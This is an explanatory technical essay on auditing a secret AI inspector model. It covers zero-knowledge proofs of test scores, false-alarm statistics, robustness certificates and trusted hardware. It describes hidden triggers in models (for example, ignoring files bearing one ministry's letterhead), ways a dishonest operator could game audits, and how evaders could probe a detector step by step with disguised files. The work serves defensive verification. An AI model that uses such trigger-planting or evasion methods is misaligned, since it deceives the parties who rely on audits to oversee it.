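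Average loss is a poor guide to false alarms. Suppose one inspector gives NO a probability of 90% on each of 1,000 compliant files. It raises no false alarms, and its average loss is 0.105. A second inspector gives NO a probability of 99% on 980 of the files and 1% on the other 20. It raises 20 false alarms, but its average loss is 0.102. An auditor that compared only average loss would prefer the second inspector.

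The specification should therefore count wrong verdicts. The protocol allows this because a different measure changes only the last part of the calculation. Liang and colleagues expect such changes to add little to the proving time as long as the model doesn't have to run twice.

The parties need a test with planted violations as well as a ceiling on false alarms, because an inspector that always answers NO would never raise a false alarm. They can check for bias with a measure that subtracts the score on one group of files from the score on another. For example, it could compare the false-alarm rates for two countries.

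### From image classifiers to 13 billion parameters

Kang and colleagues tested their proofs on MobileNet v2, a small network that recognises objects in photographs. Proving the output of the largest version they tried took 41 minutes for one image. They estimated that proving the smallest version's accuracy to within five percentage points would cost about $100, and that proving it to within one point would cost about $2,500.

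Two papers from 2024 turned such proofs into more general audits. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, the system of audits on request mentioned earlier, and demonstrated it on image classifiers and a small film recommender. One audit checked whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film by comparing its score with those of a random sample of other films. The proofs cost 42 cents with 600 samples, enough to locate the film's rank to within five percentage points, and $10.59 with 14,979 samples, enough to locate it to within one. An audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456, so testing the finished model was far cheaper than proving how it was trained.

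In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) focused on test results and did not cover training. Their toolkit, ezkl, converts models from a common file format into a form that a proof system can handle. They used it on models ranging from linear regression to nanoGPT, a small language model. Proving a single run of nanoGPT took 46 minutes, even though the model had only 250,000 parameters.

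Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Each figure is for a single text of 512 tokens, or about one page. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The inspectorate also has to commit to the weights once per version, which takes roughly half an hour at 13 billion parameters.

These times are sums of separate measurements. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of a language model on made-up numbers, using matrices the same size as those in the real models, and estimated some of the other times from those measurements. They did not time a complete proof that links all the operations. They also had the graphics processor to themselves, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared it. A complete system would probably take somewhat longer than the published times.

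### How many cases a 0.1% ceiling needs

Suppose the specification says that the inspector may raise a false alarm on at most 0.1% of compliant files. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random compliant files produce no false alarm at all is $(1-p)^n$. The parties want this chance to be at most 5% for any inspector that exceeds the ceiling, so they need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 2994.2 .$$

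Finding no false alarms in 2,995 random cases supports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Medical researchers similarly need to bound the rate of side effects when a small trial of a new treatment produces none. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a simple formula for this that works at any confidence level.

The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not how likely a particular inspector is to be good. An inspector with a false-alarm rate exactly at the 0.1% ceiling would still pass one time in twenty. If the inspectorate updates the model every month for ten years, it will run the test 120 times. If all 120 versions had that rate, about six would pass, and the chance of at least one passing would be 99.8%.

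To keep 95% confidence across all 120 updates, the parties can divide the 5% by 120 and allow each test about a 0.04% chance of passing a bad version. The chance that any bad version passes is then at most the sum of the 120 chances, which is 5%. Replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/120 gives 7,780 cases per update. Each test is 120 times stricter but needs only 2.6 times as many cases, because the number of cases grows with the logarithm of the strictness.

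If each case is a text of 512 tokens, running 7,780 proofs one after another at 131 seconds each would take about 12 days. For the models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proofs would take between 3.7 and 5.3 days. The cases don't depend on each other, so an inspectorate with 12 graphics processors could finish the 12-day job in a day. It could also use a faster proof system, because the order of committing and testing works with any proof system. At FlashProve's speed, the same four million tokens would take about 10 hours on one newer processor.

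Longer files would increase proving time steeply, because softmax, a part of attention, took more than half of the proving time for the smaller models that Liang and colleagues tested.

A rule of zero false alarms is also hard on good inspectors. One with a true rate of 0.01%, ten times better than the ceiling requires, would still raise at least one false alarm in 7,780 cases more than half the time. The parties can solve this by using more cases and tolerating a few alarms:

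| Test for a 0.1% ceiling | Cases | False alarms allowed | Chance that an inspector with a 0.01% rate passes | Proving time in sequence at 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 2,995 | 0 | 74% | 4.5 days |
| 120 updates | 7,780 | 0 | 46% | 12 days |
| 120 updates | 14,200 | 3 | 94% | 22 days |

The last option seems best to me only in the sense that it wastes fewer good updates.

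An inspectorate that had to discard half of its good versions would soon press for a looser ceiling, and ten extra days of computing is a small burden to accept to avoid that.

For planted violations, the parties will accept a higher error rate, so they need a different calculation. Luck and colleagues give an example with 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points. If the parties want the inspector to miss at most 5% of violations, they let it pass if it misses at most 7% of the sample. A version with a true miss rate of 5% or less then passes at least 99.9% of the time, and one with a true miss rate above 9% fails at least 99.9% of the time. A version between 5% and 9% may pass or fail. Halving the margin to one percentage point takes 40,000 cases.

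### Comparing the update with the previous version

An update can raise the inspector's overall score and still make it wrong on cases it used to get right. Suppose the old version is right on 9,500 of 10,000 cases and the new one on 9,600. The new version may have corrected 300 old mistakes and made 200 new ones. If all 200 new mistakes involve one country's files, that country has good reason to object.

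Researchers call an answer that changes from right to wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong:

$$\text{NFR} = \Pr[c_{\text{new}}=0 \mid c_{\text{old}}=1],$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the rate is 200 out of 9,500, or 2.1%.

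Negative flips are common in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of more than 60% for some combinations of update and task, and finds more flips when the new model is only slightly better than the old one, as is usual for a routine update. The highest rates may overstate the problem for an inspector, because some tasks use a continuous score, such as summary quality, where any slight decline can count as a flip. Checking only borderline cases would be a mistake, however. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which studies image classifiers, finds that flips can in extreme cases affect answers that the old model gave with high confidence.

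zkLLMPoT can compare two committed models, with the previous version as a second secret in the proof. An inspectorate could use this to prove that the new version agrees with the old one on at least 99.5% of settled cases, meaning past cases whose correct verdict nobody disputes. Running both models in the proof roughly doubles the work. If the inspectorate already proved the old verdicts when it issued them, it can reuse those proofs and prove only the new verdicts.

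The inspectorate has already seen the settled cases, so it could train the new version to repeat the old verdicts on those files and behave differently on others. The comparison is therefore more informative on fresh files. These don't need labels at first, because the parties can begin by counting how often the two versions disagree. Experts then need to look only at the disagreements, though this requires the inspectorate to disclose which files they are.

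Small changes can also add up. If each update may change 0.5% of verdicts, 120 updates could change as many as 60%. The parties should also compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as the last version whose weights they were allowed to examine. They can run that version themselves, so the inspectorate has to prove only the new version's verdicts.

### Who supplies and labels the cases

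In zkLLMPoT, the inspectorate sees the challenge set to run the model on it. It could train the next version on those cases, so the parties can't reuse them. Luck and colleagues likewise conclude that a secure audit is unlikely if the auditor reuses test data that the provider has largely learned. At 7,780 cases per update, 120 updates need about 934,000 fresh compliant files.

The inspectorate shouldn't supply the files, since it could choose ones it had trained on. A single inspected party shouldn't supply them either. It would be better for several parties to contribute files to a large pool and publish a commitment to it. After the inspectorate has committed to the weights, the parties would jointly generate a random number and use it to draw the cases. If some files are too confidential for the other parties to see, the proof can refer to them through commitments, as it does for verdicts.

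Mislabelled files could easily make an accurate inspector fail the test. If one in 1,000 of the files labelled compliant actually contained a violation, a set of 2,995 would include about three such files, and the inspector would fail for correctly flagging them. Experts from more than one party should therefore check each label. After a failed test, the inspectorate could also be allowed to disclose the files that caused the alarms and ask the experts to recheck them.

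The statistics apply only to files like those in the pool. If the parties fill it with short, tidy documents written for the purpose, a good score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a real inspection, where the files include scanned invoices and half-finished spreadsheets. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that a complete audit must establish that the input data are genuine and were converted correctly into the model's input format.

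The inspectorate can get realistic, fresh cases by running the new version alongside the old one for a trial period after the commitment. The old version stays in force, and the inspectorate proves what the new one outputs on the same incoming files. It can't have trained the new version on these files, because they arrived after the commitment. But the trial delays the update, which gives evaders more time to exploit the old version, and the experts still have to label a random sample of the files.

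### Counting failed attempts

An inspectorate whose model fails can commit to another one and try again. A version with a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1% passes the 2,995-case test about 5% of the time. With 20 attempts on fresh cases, the chance of at least one pass is 64%. Every attempt can use the same model, because the inspectorate can commit to the same weights with a new random number each time, and the parties can't tell that the model is the same.

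Kang and colleagues discourage repeated attempts by requiring a provider to put down a large deposit for each model it enters and to forfeit money if the model misses the accuracy target. This may deter a company that sells predictions, but an inspectorate with a government budget might just pay for the extra attempts.

Counting the attempts is simpler. The parties can require the inspectorate to publish every commitment in a public log before it receives any test cases, and treat an abandoned test as a failure. The error allowance then has to cover all the commitments, not just the versions that pass. If the parties allow for 240 attempts over ten years instead of 120, each test needs 8,473 cases instead of 7,780. That is only 9% more, so they can leave ample room for honest failures.

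### What a score gives away

The auditor in zkLLMPoT learns the exact score. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the procedure but may try to work out the weights from what it receives. An inspected party might instead choose the challenge set to learn something useful from the score. If it submits one disguised violation and receives the loss, it learns how confident the inspector is about that file. It could then change a few words and see in the next test whether the disguise had improved.

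The inspectorate can avoid this by proving only that the score lies in the acceptance band. It already commits to the score, so it can use a lookup to prove that it is 0, 1, 2 or 3 without opening the commitment. The parties then learn one bit, pass or fail. The exact number of false alarms in 14,200 cases could reveal up to about 14 bits, and the individual verdicts could reveal up to 14,200 bits.

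South and colleagues discuss the same choice. The easiest way to publish a test result is to release the proofs for all the cases together, but the proofs contain the model's outputs, which others could use to train a copy. An additional proof can combine them and release only the final accuracy. This takes more computing and prevents outsiders from looking for problems nobody had thought of. South and colleagues mention face recognition, where a good overall accuracy can hide much worse results for some groups. If the inspectorate releases only a pass or fail, the parties have to decide in advance which groups to test separately.

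Even a one-bit, pass-or-fail result can help an evader who controls the cases. If the rule allows no false alarms, a party could slip a single disguised violation into the pool of compliant files. If that file is drawn and the inspector passes the test, the party knows that the disguise works. Allowing three false alarms makes this harder, because a pass no longer shows that the inspector cleared every file. Drawing from a large pool also helps. If the parties draw 14,200 cases from a million, any particular file has only a 1.4% chance of being drawn, and the party need not be told whether it was.

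### Rare behaviour that random cases miss

Suppose again that the inspector ignores violations in files with a certain ministry's letterhead. If those files contain 1% of the planted violations, the inspector's overall detection rate falls by at most one percentage point, so the inspector can still pass.

A separate test for that ministry would expose the problem. If the inspector catches all of 59 random violations from the ministry's files, the parties can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of them. At 131 seconds each, the proofs take just over two hours. The parties could run such a test for every ministry they are worried about, with more cases in each test to keep the same confidence across all of them.

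They can't do this for a trigger they haven't thought of, such as an unusual phrase in a footnote. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that doesn't depend on test cases. They repeatedly change the weights slightly and record how much the model's error on its training data rises each time. Large or unstable rises are a warning sign. In their experiments, the measure flagged models with hidden triggers even when test accuracy did not. For VGG-11, the image network that Kaizen was tested on, the zero-knowledge proof of this measure took 89 minutes, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours for proving all of the training.

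The measure is a statistical indicator, so a good value doesn't prove that a model has no trigger. Tan and colleagues also assume that the training data are authentic and that the provider could not choose or forge them. An inspectorate that had planted the letterhead files itself would violate that assumption. To rule out a trigger, the parties would need a guarantee that also covers untested inputs.

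## Proving that a hidden network behaves well on every input in a region

If the inspectorate proved that no letterhead changes the verdict, the parties could stop guessing which ministry's letterhead to test. PANDA, the system from *Certified but Private*, can prove statements about every input in a region for networks with up to 2.9 million parameters. So far, each region has covered only small changes to a single input, and the networks have been much simpler than a language model.

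### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an input if no small change to that input alters the answer. Take an inspector that calculates one score for YES and one for NO and gives the answer with the higher score. Suppose it answers NO on a file $x_0$, which it reads as a list of numbers. It is locally robust there, with radius $\varepsilon$, if

$$f_{\text{YES}}(x)\le f_{\text{NO}}(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon \text{ for all } i.$$

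Each number may rise or fall by at most $\varepsilon$, and all of them may change at once. For a file of two numbers, 0.30 and 0.70, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the region is a square that runs from 0.25 to 0.35 in one direction and from 0.65 to 0.75 in the other. For an image of 784 pixels, the region is a 784-dimensional box.

An evader can't escape a robust YES by slightly retouching the file, and a smudge on a scan can't turn a compliant party's robust NO into an accusation. But a robust verdict can still be wrong. For example, an inspector that outputs NO for every file is robust everywhere, including on files that should get a YES.

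### Why exact checking gets out of hand

The inspectorate can't run the network on every point in a box, so it needs an argument that covers all of them together.

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the worst output in a box is easy to find. But if 20 ReLUs can each be on or off somewhere in the box, there may be about a million combinations to check, and with 300 there may be more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Exact checking is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a method that avoids this growth for every network.

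*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves robustness by working through these combinations, each of which holds in one flat-sided piece of the input space. The search starts in the piece containing the input, crosses the nearest wall, then the next nearest, and stops at the first wall where the network's answer changes. The distance to that wall is the radius within which the answer stays the same. To reduce the computation needed for the proof, the prover measures the distance to the infinite plane containing each wall, which may underestimate the radius but never overestimates it.

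FairProof aims to show that a network treats similar people alike. Suppose an inspector's input includes a country code with three possible values, and a file gets the same verdict with all three. The prover repeats the search for each country, finds safe radii of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, and can then certify the smallest, 0.2. As long as the rest of the file changes by less than that, the verdict stays the same for all three countries.

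A suspicious country would want this certificate, but FairProof can produce it only for tiny networks. Before the first query, the prover has to find a point inside every piece, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers, the largest of which had eight units in one layer and two in the other. For a dataset of German loan applicants, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 kilobytes. It also revealed how many walls the search had crossed, which leaks a little information about the hidden weights. PANDA reports trying FairProof's method on a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 20 units, where the preparation had not finished after 12 hours.

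### Bounding the output with straight lines

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids going through the combinations by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, one that never rises above it and one that never drops below it. Sums and multiples of straight lines are still straight lines, so the whole network lies between two linear formulas in the input. The lower formula's minimum and the upper formula's maximum over a box of inputs are certified bounds on the network's output.

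Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units that both compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$. The output is 0.5 plus the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0.5. The inspectorate wants to prove only that the output is positive.

Between −1 and 1, the ReLU stays below the line $0.5x+0.5$, which joins its two endpoints, and above the constant line 0. To find the lowest possible output, CROWN uses the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second, because the network subtracts the second:

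$$0.5+0-(0.5x+0.5)=-0.5x.$$

This is −0.5 at $x=1$, so it doesn't prove the true claim that the output is positive. CROWN also allows the lower line $x$, which gives $0.5x$, but the minimum is also −0.5, at $x=-1$.

The calculation doesn't account for both units receiving the same $x$. At $x=1$ it allows the first unit to be 0 while the second is 1, which can't happen. Choosing better lines helps only a little. A lower line of $0.5x$ raises the bound to 0, and no choice can raise it further, because at $x=0$ every valid upper line is at least 0.5 and every valid lower line is at most 0. If the constant in the network were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the original lines would give a bound of 0.5 and the proof would succeed. CROWN therefore needs the network's margin to be larger than the slack between the lines.

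Splitting the region also solves the toy case. Both ReLUs are off between −1 and 0 and on between 0 and 1, so the lines fit exactly in each half and give 0.5. But halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce $2^{784}$ boxes. Verification programs choose better splits, though in the worst case the number of pieces still doubles with every undecided ReLU.

Another remedy is to track how the units vary together. According to the lay summary of *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and Zhang, 2025), the methods that do this accurately are too slow for big networks, while the fast ones are overly cautious. *SDP-CROWN* combines the two approaches and gets bounds that can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times tighter, where $n$ is the number of units. The networks the paper describes as large have up to 2.47 million parameters, and the method has full access to their weights. PANDA's biggest network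 is about the same size, so the difficulty of calculating useful bounds now seems to limit such proofs at least as much as the cryptography does.

In a deeper network, CROWN needs the range of each unit's input before it can draw the lines. It works forward one layer at a time, and for each layer it traces the lines back to the original input. Doubling the number of layers therefore quadruples the work. Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the work by eight, because most of it is multiplying square matrices.

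The number of true claims CROWN misses depends heavily on the network and the region. In PANDA's tests, CROWN certified all 100 images for the largest ReLU network, which recognises handwritten digits. It certified 54 of 100 inputs for a small network that sorts medical queries by risk, and only 3 of 100 for one that distinguishes human text from a robot's. Some of the uncertified inputs may really have been fragile, rather than true claims that CROWN missed.

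The radius also strongly affects how many images can be certified. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, used CROWN's bounds on another digit network, with three layers of 256 units. They certified 49 of 100 images at a radius of 0.015, about four of the 255 steps between black and white, and none at a radius of 0.1.

### Proving the lines without proving the search for them

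PANDA's prover first runs CROWN outside the proof. It then commits to the weights and to everything CROWN calculated, including each line, each unit's range and each intermediate matrix. The proof shows that these numbers are consistent with each other and that the final bound is good enough. Like proofs of verdicts, it uses sum-checks for the matrix products and lookups for the rest.

The proof must show that each line stays on the correct side of the unit's curve over the unit's whole range. It doesn't have to show how the prover found the lines, because an inspectorate that chose needlessly loose ones would only make its own claim harder to prove.

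For a ReLU, this takes a few equations. The upper line must meet the ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower line must pass through zero and have a slope $a$ satisfying $a(a-1)=0$, so $a$ is either 0 or 1.

Some networks instead use curved units, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises in an S shape from −1 to 1. A line could be above such a curve at a thousand test points and dip below it between two of them. PANDA rules this out by checking just four points: the two ends of the range and the places where the curve has the same slope as the line, of which there are at most two, one on each side of zero. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest at one of these points, so a line that is above the curve at all of them is above it throughout the range.

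Suppose a unit's input ranges from −2 to 2, and the inspectorate proposes the upper line $0.42z+0.2$. Tanh has a slope of 0.42 at about −1 and 1:

| Input $z$ | tanh | Line $0.42z+0.2$ | Line $0.42z+0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.96 | −0.64 | −0.49 |
| −1 | −0.76 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.19 |

The first line passes at both ends but fails at 1, where it is below the curve. The second passes at all four points, so it is a valid upper line.

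A complication is that one of the equal-slope points may lie outside the unit's range, where the line doesn't need to be above the curve. If the proof revealed when this happened, it would leak information about the range, and so about the weights. PANDA avoids the leak with a single test that covers both cases. If $u$ is the top of the range, $z_2$ the right-hand equal-slope point, and $h$ the line, the prover shows that

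$$(u-z_2)\,\bigl(h(z_2)-\tanh(z_2)\bigr)\ge 0.$$

When $z_2$ is inside the range, the first factor is positive, so the test passes only if the line is at or above the curve. When $z_2$ is outside the range, the first factor is negative. The lines CROWN chooses are at or below the curve there, so the second factor is zero or negative and the test still passes.

### A few minutes for each input

These are the results for PANDA's largest networks, each with 2.9 million parameters, on one core of an ordinary processor:

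| Type of unit | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 226 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 17 MB |
| Sigmoid (another S-shaped curve) | 327 seconds | 14.1 seconds | 31 MB |
| Tanh | 334 seconds | 14.3 seconds | 32 MB |

CROWN alone takes about 0.44 seconds on the ReLU network, so the proof makes the calculation roughly 500 times slower. On the small FairProof network that both systems can handle, PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof took 66, but FairProof's proof was much smaller and quicker to check.

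The published times are for code without the zero-knowledge layer. *Certified but Private* estimates that adding it would increase proving time by a small constant factor, and warns against using the present code to protect secret weights. The missing layer is not a fundamental obstacle for an inspectorate, because zero-knowledge versions of the underlying protocols exist.

Each proof covers the box around one input, so the inspectorate would need 7,780 proofs to check robustness on a challenge set of 7,780 files. At 226 seconds each, that is about 20 days on one core, or one day on 20 cores. Verification programs can sometimes save work by reusing parts of one certificate for another input. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the success rate varies widely, so the inspectorate shouldn't count on it.

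Even thousands of boxes cover almost none of the possible inputs. Covering all 784-pixel images would take more than $10^{1190}$ boxes with a radius of 0.015. A hidden trigger outside the boxes would therefore go unnoticed, as it would in random testing.

The parties could choose a more useful region than a small box. PANDA uses the same radius for every number in the input, but CROWN's final step works just as well with a different radius for each. To show that verdicts on versions of a file can't leak an encryption key, the inspectorate could keep the rest of the file fixed and let the numbers that represent the key take any value from 0 to 1. The same approach could cover a letterhead. But such a region is much wider in some directions than a box of radius 0.015, so the lines would fit worse and the proof would be more likely to fail.

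Failed proofs could also help evaders. If the inspectorate proves robustness on 95 named files out of 100, it reveals that the other five may be worth attacking. Proving only that at least 90 of the files are robust, without saying which, would be safer. PANDA doesn't offer this, but its certificates consist of committed numbers, so a further proof could probably count how many certificates pass.

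In *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025), the prover runs the network on random inputs instead of producing a certificate, and the verifier can check the randomness. This takes less computation but gives only a statistical guarantee, and random sampling seldom finds the rare inputs that an evader searches for.

### Rounding errors in the bounds

PANDA does its calculations in whole numbers, and rounding can make a bound invalid. Suppose the exact calculation shows that the YES score is at most 0.004 higher than the NO score. This doesn't prove that the verdict stays NO, but if the prover rounds 0.004 down to 0.00, the claim passes anyway.

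Making the whole-number model the official inspector doesn't solve this problem, because the prover also rounds the bounds. *Certified but Private* acknowledges that it hasn't shown that an accepted proof guarantees robustness, even for the whole-number model.

The evidence that the errors are harmless is experimental. PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 6.3% on the digit networks, and by 12.6% on the FairProof network, where PANDA used coarser rounding. PANDA also accepted every claim that CROWN had certified, so rounding didn't make it reject good claims. But the tests included only inputs that CROWN had certified, so they don't show how often PANDA would accept a claim that CROWN rejects, which is what an inspected party should worry about.

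Azkaban, another system from 2026, uses interval analysis to guarantee that rounding never makes a false claim pass, according to *Certified but Private*. Interval analysis generally does this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that any error makes the result more cautious. Azkaban takes longer than PANDA to produce a proof, and its proofs are much larger. *Certified but Private* suggests that PANDA could adopt the same technique. An inspectorate should probably wait for that before using PANDA, because a dishonest inspectorate could search for networks and files where the rounding errors favour it.

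### Fairness between whole groups

A country may care less about small changes to one file than about whether the inspector accuses it more often than other countries. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on such differences in 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. That network is 16 times as large as PANDA's biggest, but FAIRZK proves a different kind of statement from PANDA, and its bound can be very loose.

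FairZK needs two facts about the inputs of each group. One is how far apart the groups' averages are on each feature, and the other is how far any individual can be from the average of its group. For a simple model with weights $w$ and a sigmoid at the end, the difference between the groups' average outputs is at most

$$\tfrac14\,|w\cdot\delta|+\tfrac12\,|w|\cdot\Delta,$$

where $\delta$ lists the differences between the averages, $\Delta$ lists the largest distances from them, and $|w|$ is $w$ without its minus signs.

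Suppose an inspector uses two features with weights 0.5 and 0.2. Two countries' files have the same average on each feature, and no file is more than 1 away from the average on either. Then $\delta$ is zero and the bound is $\tfrac12(0.5+0.2)=0.35$, so FairZK would certify that the countries' average outputs differ by no more than 35 percentage points. But they could differ by at most about 2.3 points, because only the slight bend in the sigmoid can make them differ.

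The bound can loosen quickly in deep networks. A unit with 100 weights of size 0.1 can multiply the possible spread by 10, and the next layer can multiply it again. Two rates can't differ by more than 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues call their result a "fairness score" and report that it correlates closely with the real fairness of the models they tested. The score is therefore useful for comparing models, but anyone who wants a guarantee needs the bound itself to be small.

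FairZK is fast because it summarises each layer with a few quantities, such as the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The prover computes this number outside the proof, then proves it is correct to within a small error, much as PANDA does with its lines. The summary doesn't depend on any particular input, so a single proof covers all populations with the stated averages and spreads.

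OATH, by Franzese and colleagues, measures group fairness from proven outputs on a sample of cases. According to Zhang and colleagues, it reduces the number of proofs needed from a million to 7,600, but would still take about four days (343,000 seconds) for a network with 62,000 parameters. Its result is statistical, like the test scores that an inspectorate can prove on a challenge set. OATH may still be the better choice for an inspector, because an accurate estimate of the difference between two countries' false-alarm rates is more useful than a certain but very loose limit on it.

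### Hiding the file as well as the weights

In PANDA, the file and the radius are part of the public statement. But an inspected party may want to learn whether the inspector is robust on a confidential file without showing that file to the inspectorate. SecureCROWN, built by Song and colleagues, allows this by having the two sides run CROWN together on numbers that neither can read.

Each side splits its secret numbers into two random-looking shares. If numbers wrap round at 100, the inspectorate could split a weight of 37 into 81 and 56, keep the 81 and send the 56 to the party. Either share alone could belong to any weight. The two sides add numbers by adding their shares, and multiply them using random values that a trusted dealer distributes beforehand. Only the party learns the bound. The calculation takes 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. In every test,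 it gave the same answer as ordinary CROWN about whether the claim was proved, including for many inputs that CROWN could not certify.

SecureCROWN's security guarantee assumes that both sides follow the procedure, though they may try to learn more than they should. A dishonest inspectorate could enter the weights of a different, more robust network, and the basic protocol would not detect the switch. Song and colleagues discuss how to add protection against participants who break the rules. An inspectorate would also have to prove that the shared weights match its published commitment.

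The result convinces only the party that took part, because it comes with no proof to show others. It also reveals the exact bound, which, like exact test scores, would help an evader improve a disguise step by step. If the inspectorate offers such checks at all, it should limit their number and release only a pass or fail for each.

### From digit recognisers to a language model

PANDA, FairProof, FairZK and SecureCROWN all work on fully connected networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every number. Language models are much bigger and also perform operations that these systems don't cover.

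An inspector with 64 layers that represents each token with 5,120 numbers would be 16 times as deep and 5 times as wide as PANDA's largest network, so CROWN would need about $16^2\times5^3$, or 32,000 times as much work. Its running time would grow from 0.44 seconds to about four hours for a single token. If the inspector reads 1,024 tokens and CROWN treats them all as one very wide layer, the time rises to about 480,000 years. A method designed for language models would avoid most of this work, because many of their operations handle each token separately. But faster proofs alone won't be enough, because these times don't include any cryptography.

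Attention, which relates the tokens to each other, makes the bounds looser because it multiplies pairs of activations, whereas the networks above multiply activations only by fixed weights. Linear bounds for such products exist, but they are loose. If two activations both range from −1 to 1, the standard bounds allow their product to be anything from −1 to 1 even when both are 0. Softmax then takes exponentials of sums of these products, and the next layer starts from the wider range. After 64 layers, the bounds could easily be too wide to prove anything.

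A small box also describes text edits poorly. A language model turns each token into a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and replacing "bought" with "acquired" is a jump from one point to another. A box that contains both points also contains a vast number of points that correspond to no word. The certificate has to cover those too, so it may fail because of inputs that could never occur.

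Some regions that matter to the parties are small enough for the inspectorate to check every input, so it doesn't need bounds. For example, if the region is 200 versions of a file that differ only in letterhead, the inspectorate can run the inspector on each version and prove each verdict. At FlashProve's speed and 1,024 tokens per version, this takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. The result is exact, and the method already works for a full-sized language model.

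The number of versions limits this approach. If an evader can choose between two wordings at 20 places in the file, there are about a million versions, and the proofs would take 112 days on one processor. An inspectorate with a hundred processors could finish in just over a day. With 30 such places, it would need about three years for a single file.

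## Checking the hidden update inside a sealed machine

Going by FlashProve's ratio of 72, running the inspector on a million versions of one file would take about a day and a half without proofs, instead of 112 days with them. But the inspected parties would have no reason to believe the results unless it ran on a sealed machine, a computer that both sides trust to run agreed code on secret data. The inspectorate would load the hidden weights, the parties would load their tests, and the machine would release only the agreed result.

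### A signed plan inside a shielded chip

Some processors, like those in Duddu and He's prototype, keep a running program's memory unreadable even to the computer's owner. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then compare the hash with that of the program they reviewed.

An "auditor in a box", which exists as a prototype from 2026, adds a contract to this hardware. Both sides sign a plan that names the inputs, every step of the computation and every output. With small changes, they could use it to test a hidden update:

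1. The inspectorate publishes a commitment to the new weights.
2. Both sides sign a plan for the test.
3. The box starts, and both sides check the signed hash of its program.
4. The inspectorate encrypts the weights, and the parties encrypt their test files, so that only the box can read them.
5. The box checks the weights against the commitment, runs the tests, and releases a signed pass or fail.

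The prototype uses a public model as the auditor so that both sides can examine it, but this would also let evaders practise on it. In the procedure above, the weights are instead a secret input to a test program that both sides have read. The chip attests only to that program, which outputs the commitment that the weights matched. This avoids the difficulty that Shumailov and colleagues saw in attesting to a model with unknown weights.

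The parties can also keep their test files secret. zkLLMPoT needs fresh files for every update, but with the box the parties could reuse the same 7,780 files, because the inspectorate learns only one bit from each attempt. They would still have to limit the number of attempts, because an inspectorate that submitted thousands of slightly different models could gradually learn about the files from the results.

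A program in the box could also search for hidden triggers. It would use the weights to calculate which changes to a file move the verdict furthest, as an evader would with a published model, and report only how many files it disguised. If the search takes 1,000 steps on a file of 1,024 tokens, and each step takes three times as much arithmetic as a verdict, the box would need about six minutes per file. At FlashProve's speed, proving the same search would take nearly eight hours, and FlashProve can't yet prove the backward passes it requires. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a trigger, but it is a harder test than trying random files.

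The prototype isn't ready to withstand determined opponents. As released, it lets anyone sign in as either party and see that party's data. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has demonstrated a similar evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The aim is to let a tester evaluate a model without revealing its questions to the developer or seeing the developer's weights.

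This method depends on the chip's security, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from shielded chips. Someone who extracted the signing key could produce a genuine-looking report of a test that never took place. An inspectorate that hosts the machine could attack the chip to fake a pass, while an inspected party that hosts it could attack the chip to read the weights. Companies might accept these risks, but rival states would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer not to help its own government.

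### Three machines that check one another

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't try to find a chip that both sides trust. It points out that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemistry of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

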